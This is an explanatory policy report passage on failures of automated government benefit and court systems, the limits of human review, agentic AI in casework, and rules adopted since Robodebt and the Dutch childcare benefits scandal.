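Automated systems can also fail without causing a scandal. The Australian apportionment error lasted 16 years, probably in part because the sums were small and some of the mistakes favoured claimants. Alston reports that Sweden's employment service had to abandon a complex digital system after as many as 15 percent of its decisions were probably wrong. That failure attracted far less attention abroad than Robodebt.

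Much depends on whether anyone can get access to the evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists legal and political challenges to government benefit systems and records how much evidence became accessible and whether each challenge succeeded. Among 15 of these cases, all seven with full access succeeded. Of the six with partial access, two succeeded and four were ongoing. Of the two with no access, one succeeded and one failed. This suggests that access helps challenges succeed, but success can also lead to access. Most of the Robodebt emails became public through the Royal Commission, three years after the government had abandoned averaging.

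In democracies, courts and the press exposed most of the known errors. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the ruling as one of the first anywhere to halt a digital welfare system on human rights grounds. In 2018 a Polish court had struck down a scheme for sorting unemployed people. Kenya's High Court let the government continue registering people for a biometric identity system but barred it from making services conditional on joining. According to Alston, the government reportedly threatened to withdraw benefits from unregistered people anyway.

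Democracies do not always expose failures quickly. Robodebt lasted more than four years, even though a free press reported on it for almost three of them, and critics of Aadhaar have reportedly faced harassment and surveillance in India. But Australians could eventually compel officials to testify, and Dutch journalists could keep publishing after the tax authority gave false answers.

In China and the UAE, outsiders have far fewer ways to discover such errors, so the absence of a comparable scandal is weak evidence in either direction. Even if a Chinese court uses its software very carefully, there would be little public proof of it. In Shanghai, the lawyers with the strongest reason to look for a mistake often do not know that a prediction exists.

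## Whether human review works as a check

Governments often answer critics of an automated system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Pakistan's Supreme Court, for example, wants courts to use AI only as a "facilitative tool" that leaves judges' autonomy intact, according to Geo News' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict*. The protection human review gives depends on what the reviewer can see and do, and on how people respond to a computer's answer.

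### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to know why the system reached its result, but Dutch officials never learned why their risk model selected particular parents. Facts from outside the system also help, because someone who rereads the same database entry will usually reach the same conclusion.

The reviewer also needs real authority to depart from the output. Michigan's staff had little, since they had to apply the same logic trees as the computer. The reviewer must also face no deterrent to departing from the output, even one as small as extra paperwork, as in Telangana, or a warning that a sentence is unusual, as in Jiangsu's courts.

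Time is probably the easiest of these conditions for an agency to neglect. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 flagged files a day. An eight-hour day without breaks has 480 minutes, which leaves about two and a half minutes for each file:

480 / 200 = 2.4

That is long enough to confirm that the names and sums match, but not to call an employer. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, one person can do 24 a day, and the agency needs eight or nine reviewers. An agency that has promised to cut staffing costs is unlikely to hire them.

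Paperwork leaves reviewers even less time. If accepting a result takes one click but rejecting it takes a ten-minute written explanation, a reviewer who rejects 20 of the 200 files spends 200 minutes writing and has only 1.4 minutes per file left for reading. Conscientious reviewers, who reject more files, therefore have less time to look for errors.

Even a little extra effort can deter people from correcting an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

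### Experiments on following and rejecting advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

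A second study confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They then repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is encouraging but may not last.

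Selective adherence is hard to detect from the number of overrides. An official who rejects half of the computer's recommendations looks independent, even if the rejections consistently favour one group.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" model ignored both.

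Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicants they chose did well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. That group could also see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but they followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one.

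Neither model had much influence on individual choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, calls this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But this weak influence still changed the overall pattern. Professionals favoured women when they worked without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians.

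Explanations, a warning and complete freedom to disagree were evidently not enough to make these reviewers an effective check. Part of the reason may be that their pay depended on applicants' performance, not on fairness, and the generic banking model was more accurate, at 91.7 percent against 84.5 percent. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A benefits official whose agency rewards recovered money would be in a similar position.

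### Officials and judges who use language models

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Nava, which developed a chatbot for people who help others claim benefits, describes a randomized trial in which 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits answered difficult questions of the kind clients ask. Without suggestions, they got 49 percent right. With suggestions that were 96 to 100 percent accurate, their score rose by 27 percentage points, but only to about 76 percent.

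That is a large improvement, but copying every suggestion would have given them at least 96 percent. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of psychological research, reports that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. This supports less human review only where an agency knows how accurate its system is. The researchers in Los Angeles knew their system's accuracy because they had set it themselves.

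Judges can also introduce errors. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedents correctly and ignored sympathy, which was legally irrelevant but swayed the judges. A judge reviewing GPT-4o's draft might therefore have replaced a lawful result with an unlawful one. Still, one simulated appeal does not show how a model would handle disputed facts or a witness who may be lying.

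The best evidence from working courts comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani law, with training designed for it. The second received JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. The tailored training quadrupled use of JudgeGPT compared with the general course. A district with a median share of judges in the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent, and appeals fell slightly.

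This is far less than the rise of about 50 percent in Shenzhen, but random assignment makes it much more credible that AI caused it. The specific training also made review easier by moving judges towards summarizing and improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. But the appeal rate is only a rough measure of quality, since a litigant may not notice an error or may be unable to afford an appeal.

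Many officials use AI without such training. The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) reports that 60 percent of surveyed federal judges used at least one AI tool, and that gaps in training persisted. According to the multi-country survey *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), front-line staff use generative AI at least as much as other public employees but know less about the rules for it. The survey also suggests that staff may be expected to do more work in the time AI saves. If so, a reviewer who works faster may receive more files.

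### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, most of them proposed or passed legislation. Green argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe.

Green cites research from several fields. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining a system's recommendations does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

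In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required each score to come with a list of concerns about the tool, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and if it can, it still has all the flaws on the list.

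Oversight policies also move blame down the hierarchy. Agency leaders choose the system and set the workload, but when something goes wrong, they can blame the employee who approved the result. That employee cannot redesign the software and may have had two and a half minutes to read the file. This part of the argument is convincing even without the experiments, because it follows from how agencies divide the work.

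The evidence that people override algorithms badly is more open to dispute. Whether a judge who detains more defendants is making a mistake depends partly on how one weighs liberty against the risk of crime, although treating Black defendants more harshly at the same score is hard to defend. Many experiments also leave out the main reason for having a reviewer, which is that a person can learn things the model missed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same information about applicants, and the professionals could not question the applicants to learn more.

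Green would still allow both algorithms and human review. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned form of human review works. The justification would be public, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

### The cases that a person can catch

Human review is most likely to work when a case differs from those the designers had in mind. Green acknowledges an evaluation of the Allegheny child-welfare tool which found that staff were able to override many of its errors. They may have relied on knowledge about a family that was not in the score.

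*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that, in a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, language models could trace the themes in a family's file. But they could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the goals set for the family, and they did worse as cases became more complex. The study concludes that picking out those notes takes discretion grounded in social work practice. HIIG, a German research institute, likewise considers human judgement indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that AI sped up public sector work in a field experiment, but warns against relying on it too much for complex analysis.

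Only the Allegheny evaluation directly shows reviewers correcting a government system's errors. The Canadian study shows that models have trouble with complex cases, which is a reason to involve people but does not prove that people will decide those cases correctly. The evidence therefore supports sending selected cases to well-informed staff more strongly than having someone approve every result.

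Those cases should include possible refusals, along with some ordinary-looking files picked at random in case the system has missed something like Estonia's green networks. If reviewers must explain in writing why they reject a result, they should sometimes have to explain why they accept one.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides for bias, giving reviewers feedback on their performance, and checking the fairness of final decisions as well as the software. The last check matters because a fair model can still lead to unfair decisions once people choose when to follow it.

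An agency can also measure whether its reviewers find mistakes. Suppose it secretly adds 50 files with known errors to a reviewer's monthly work, and the reviewer catches 15 of them, or 30 percent. If the reviewer handles 4,000 real files a month and 5 percent of those are wrong, about 140 of the 200 errors will get through:

200 × 0.70 = 140

The test is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. It costs little, and its result would be far more informative than an assurance that a person looks at every file.

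### When an agent takes many small steps

The discussion so far assumes that the system produces one result for a person to accept or reject. The OECD working group on agents in government explains that with agentic AI, a person sets the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. An agent handling a benefit claim might look up the claimant's income, match it to an employer, decide that a payslip is missing, write to the claimant and close the file when no answer arrives. Together, these steps amount to refusing the claim, even though each one looks like clerical work.

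Small error rates add up over such a sequence. If an agent takes 20 steps per case and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent of one another, about 18 percent of cases will contain at least one error:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Some of these errors will be harmless, and a good agent may notice and correct others. But a person can hardly check every step. A reviewer with 200 cases a day would have 4,000 steps to check and about seven seconds for each.

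Reviewing only the final result is quicker, but a consistent file can hide an early mistake. If the agent matched the claimant to the wrong employer at the second step, every later document will rest on that mistake. The reviewer will see a missing payslip and an unanswered letter, and will have no obvious reason to doubt that the claimant worked there.

A more workable arrangement lets the agent gather documents and draft letters by itself, but makes it stop before any step that could harm the claimant or is hard to undo. Closing a claim is one such step. Sending the first letter may be another, because it can start a deadline, as Michigan's questionnaires did. At each stop, the reviewer needs the original records and a log of what the agent searched for and failed to find, because the agent's own summary would repeat its mistakes.

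Whoever chooses where the agent stops for human review decides which cases a person sees. A front-line reviewer cannot catch an error in a step that the designers classed as routine, so someone has to review that classification before the agent starts work, and again whenever the agent gains a new power or access to a new database.

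## Rules adopted since the scandals, tested against the cases

Several governments have written new rules for automated decisions since Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Most would have helped with one scandal much more than the other. Rules about AI don't cover systems that only do simple arithmetic, and rules about automated decisions don't cover software that only selects cases for officials. Some of the most important rules don't apply yet. The table assumes that each rule had applied in both countries at the time of the scandals.

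| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Robodebt | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | No effect: averaging is not AI | Probably a fairer model, but the same debts |
| GDPR Article 22, as read in SCHUFA | In force | Covered, but a statute can authorize automation | Uncertain |
| Finland's law on automated decisions | In force since 2023 | Would probably have blocked it | No effect: the model only selected cases |
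| Australia's planned framework | No government bill | Depends on who audits | Depends on who audits |
| Dutch algorithm register | Running since 2022 | Might have exposed it sooner | Might have exposed it sooner |
| Dutch human rights assessment | Available since 2021 | Only if officials were candid | Only if officials were candid |

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The list in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. A drafting model like Shenzhen's would therefore be high-risk if a European court used it.

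Under the EU AI Act, a system has to count as AI before it can be high-risk, as the legal newsletter datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees would therefore almost certainly fall outside the Act.

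The Dutch risk model counts as AI because it learned its scorecard from past applications. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, describes almost the same arrangement, in which software flags benefit applications that may contain errors or fraud and a case handler takes over. The Commission classes this as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The tax authority could not have avoided that classification by pointing out that an official made the decision. It is slightly uncertain whether a childcare subsidy is an "essential" benefit. *Recital 58*, part of the preamble, says one reason for the classification is that recipients typically depend on the benefits, and families who got back 96 percent of their childcare costs certainly did.

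Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A public authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. For the Dutch model, documentation alone would have been an improvement, and someone checking for bias would probably have noticed the points for nationality. But the Act would not have changed the all-or-nothing recovery rule.

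AI that performs a narrow task or does not materially influence a decision is exempt. One of the Commission's examples is software that summarizes medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits. It is exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports, but an official with too many files may not do that. The draft guidelines do treat the exemption as narrow and require agencies to document its use, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. Under the guidelines, connected systems are also assessed as a whole, so a developer can't avoid the duties by splitting an agent into harmless-looking modules.

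### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits and courts. The amendments took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Older systems have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, and datalawgy gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for those used by public authorities. A government that introduced a risk model in December 2026 could run it for more than three and a half years before these duties applied, if it made no major changes to the design. Data protection and discrimination law would apply throughout, and the Dutch regulator condemned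 the use of nationality on those grounds.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators postponed the duties so that companies would have the technical standards first. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's general duties into technical standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and another in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date. The legislators' concern is reasonable, because a developer can hardly prove that its training data are good enough before anyone has settled what that means.

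Legislators also wanted to help European business. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, describes the amendments as part of a wider EU programme to simplify rules and reduce burdens on companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" but calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that Brussels only bought itself time. People who want stricter rules could make the same complaint. The delay leaves most of the eventual burden in place, and claimants go without the protection until it ends.

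### Scores that decide in practice

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general limit on decisions based solely on automated processing, can apply whether or not the software counts as AI, so it could cover averaging as well as a neural network. It seemed to have a different gap, which the EU's Court of Justice addressed in its SCHUFA judgment.

The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. But the lender did not know how the score was calculated, so if the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed the applicant a proper explanation. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

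Dutch parents were in much the same position, because the officials they dealt with could not explain the score either. It is harder to say whether the judgment would have protected them. An official could approve the application, so the score did not automatically lead to a refusal. But the score determined whose application the authority examined, and the authority could withhold the new payment during the examination. A parent could argue that the hold was itself a decision, serious enough for Article 22 because a family might lose its childcare place, but the SCHUFA judgment does not settle this.

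The exception for automation authorized by law would have mattered more for Robodebt. Australian law broadly authorized automation, so the protection would have depended on the safeguards parliament chose.

### Finland's conditions for automation

Finland passed a law of this kind, which took effect in May 2023. According to a study for the Nordic Council of Ministers, the new rules are in two general statutes, one on administrative procedure and one on information management, with special provisions for tax and customs.

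A Finnish authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual assessment, or if an official has already made that assessment. The system must follow rules that people wrote in advance based on the law, so machine learning cannot decide cases. The authority must test the system, monitor its quality and formally approve its use, and it must tell people when a decision was automated. An official must handle any objection to the decision.

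Robodebt would have had trouble meeting these conditions. Working out someone's earnings for a particular fortnight from an annual total, with no payslips and no reply, requires judging incomplete evidence. That is an individual assessment, so a person would have had to make it, and Human Services did not have the staff. The department could have claimed that averaging was a fixed rule, but it would have had to put the rule in writing and show how it followed from the Social Security Act.

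Finland's law would have done little about the Dutch risk model, because it regulates decisions and the model only selected which applications to check. The law therefore complements the AI Act quite well. Like Finland's law, Estonia's 2026 law reserves most discretionary decisions for officials.

The Nordic study also found that courts in the region had played little part in controlling digital administration, while ombudsmen had taken the lead. This is worrying because in Robodebt, officials misled the Ombudsman, and only the prospect of a court ruling ended the scheme.

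### Australia's unfinished framework

In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and a body to monitor and audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government would consider both. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it promised in its *AI Consumer safety priorities* to develop a framework for federal agencies, but gave no date.

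A framework that only required a statute to permit automation would not have stopped Robodebt. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's freedom-of-information regulator (the OAIC), notes that social security law has since 2001 allowed the department's secretary to use computers for any decision an officer may make. Robodebt was unlawful because it averaged people's pay, and it would have been just as unlawful if officers had done the averaging by hand.

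Other laws permit automation piecemeal. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 examples, some with safeguards and some without. New bills may have somewhat better safeguards. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a provision for automated decisions must name a person with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or agency head. The note also advises officials to consult the Attorney-General's Department before automating anything that involves judgement. But it is not official policy, and naming the secretary would have added little in Robodebt, where the secretary was already in charge.

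In November 2025, while the framework was still being prepared, the government made an automated assessment tool mandatory for aged care. Human assessors collect the information, and the tool determines the level of support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that assessors could not override the tool, and that many people whose health had worsened were placed in a lower support class when they asked for a reassessment. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by July 2026.

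Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain their automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones, and generally bar software from making discretionary judgements. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which describes these provisions, records no further stage. In her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney complains that the government's late fix for aged care covers only "clearly incorrect" results. She also says that automation, done well, frees public servants for complex cases, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

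Parliament has shown more interest in automating. On 19 August it passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS, 2026). As drafted, the bill let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. In October the government prepared to restart some of the harshest penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework, its automated system for jobseekers, more than two years after it began suspending them. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department promised IT changes and better training. Advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

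### What agencies disclose

The OAIC's review gives some evidence of how agencies follow existing disclosure rules. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automating decisions. Some of the 19 agencies that did not disclose any use may have had none to disclose, since legal authority does not prove use, but outside evidence suggested that two of them were probably automating decisions.

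A stronger duty starts on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies will have to describe decisions that computers make "solely or substantially" and that affect people's rights or interests, according to a submission by the Attorney-General's Department (2026). This could help lawyers and journalists more than claimants, who seldom read privacy policies. The duty might have revealed Robodebt's method in 2016, but the scheme lasted almost three years after the press explained that method.

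Departments have reasons for wanting lighter rules. The Department of Education asked the regulator to make sure any extra administrative burden was "appropriate and well-targeted". The Attorney-General's Department wants to avoid publishing the same information twice, and warns that disclosing algorithms could create problems with intellectual property, national security and fraud. The fraud argument is good for risk models, because applicants who knew the indicators could adjust their answers. It is much weaker for a debt calculation, because nobody can cheat the system by learning that it divides by 26, and a claimant who doesn't know this can't see what is wrong.

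The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. It began as a policy commitment, and no statute required agencies to list their systems. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5 percent of them in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The count included experiments, so a complete register need not have contained all 433, but the gap is still very large. In a 2022 audit, the court examined nine government algorithms in detail, and only three met all its basic requirements.

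The Dutch government also commissioned a human rights impact assessment, which Utrecht University published in 2021. Staff discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and method it will use, how officials will act on its output, and which rights it could affect. In 2022 the House of Representatives called for agencies to complete such an assessment before using algorithms to make judgements about people. If the tax authority had completed one honestly, someone would have had to justify the nationality indicator in writing. But the authority gave its regulator false answers about nationality, so an assessment it completed itself would probably have been no more accurate.

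### How a court stopped SyRI

The case against SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, shows that a court can intervene before a system has produced thousands of wrong debts. Authorities used SyRI in selected neighbourhoods, combining records from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A match produced a risk report, which an agency could investigate.

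Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the SyRI legislation in 2018. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. It said that the system did not learn by itself, but the judges could not verify this without the model. In February 2020 they ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between that right and the fight against fraud. They accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that outsiders could not check how SyRI worked. The government did not appeal.

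The organizations challenged the SyRI legislation itself, so the government could not avoid a ruling by settling one person's case, as happened in Robodebt. Publication of SyRI's legal basis also helped them by revealing that the system existed. Toeslagen's risk model had no comparable statute, and parents could not easily challenge a model they had never heard of.

### How Amsterdam tested and dropped Smart Check

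Amsterdam built a statistical model called Smart Check to find a fairer way to choose which welfare applications to investigate, but stopped it after a pilot. A 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* followed the project in detail.

The model learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings they could inspect. Even so, tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The team changed the weight of cases in the training data, and the difference almost disappeared.

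In spring 2023 the city tried the revised model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed it. The city abandoned Smart Check that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

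With only 1,600 applications, few people in any one group were wrongly flagged, so some of the reversal may have been chance. The city did not need to resolve this, because a model that led to more people being investigated without finding more errors was not worth having, even if it treated every group alike. A test on old data alone would have missed this failure.

Amsterdam spent half a million euros on Smart Check, a system nobody will use, but the Dutch government has set aside more than 20,000 times as much to compensate parents in the childcare scandal. The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the project throughout. It had no veto, but its opposition made it harder for the city to explain away poor results.

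### Checking the results instead of the paperwork

Amsterdam's assessment worked because the people running it reported results they did not like. Much of the AI Act depends on similar honesty, since developers of benefits and court systems normally check their own compliance, without an outside certifier. Given Robodebt, an Australian department could plausibly complete a misleading risk assessment.

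An outside auditor who tests results has less need to trust the agency. Suppose one had picked 20 Robodebt debts at random in 2016, obtained the payslips from employers and recalculated each debt. At the 95 percent error rate in the department's own 2014 analysis, the auditor would have expected about 19 of them to be wrong:

20 × 0.95 = 19

This would have taken a few weeks, and the result would have been visible even with a legal opinion missing. The Dutch scorecard was even easier to test. An auditor could have entered the same application twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and compared the scores.

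To do this, an auditor needs the power to obtain records, access to the working system, and the right to publish. The monitoring body that the Royal Commission recommended could have these powers, but more than three years later Australia has not created it.
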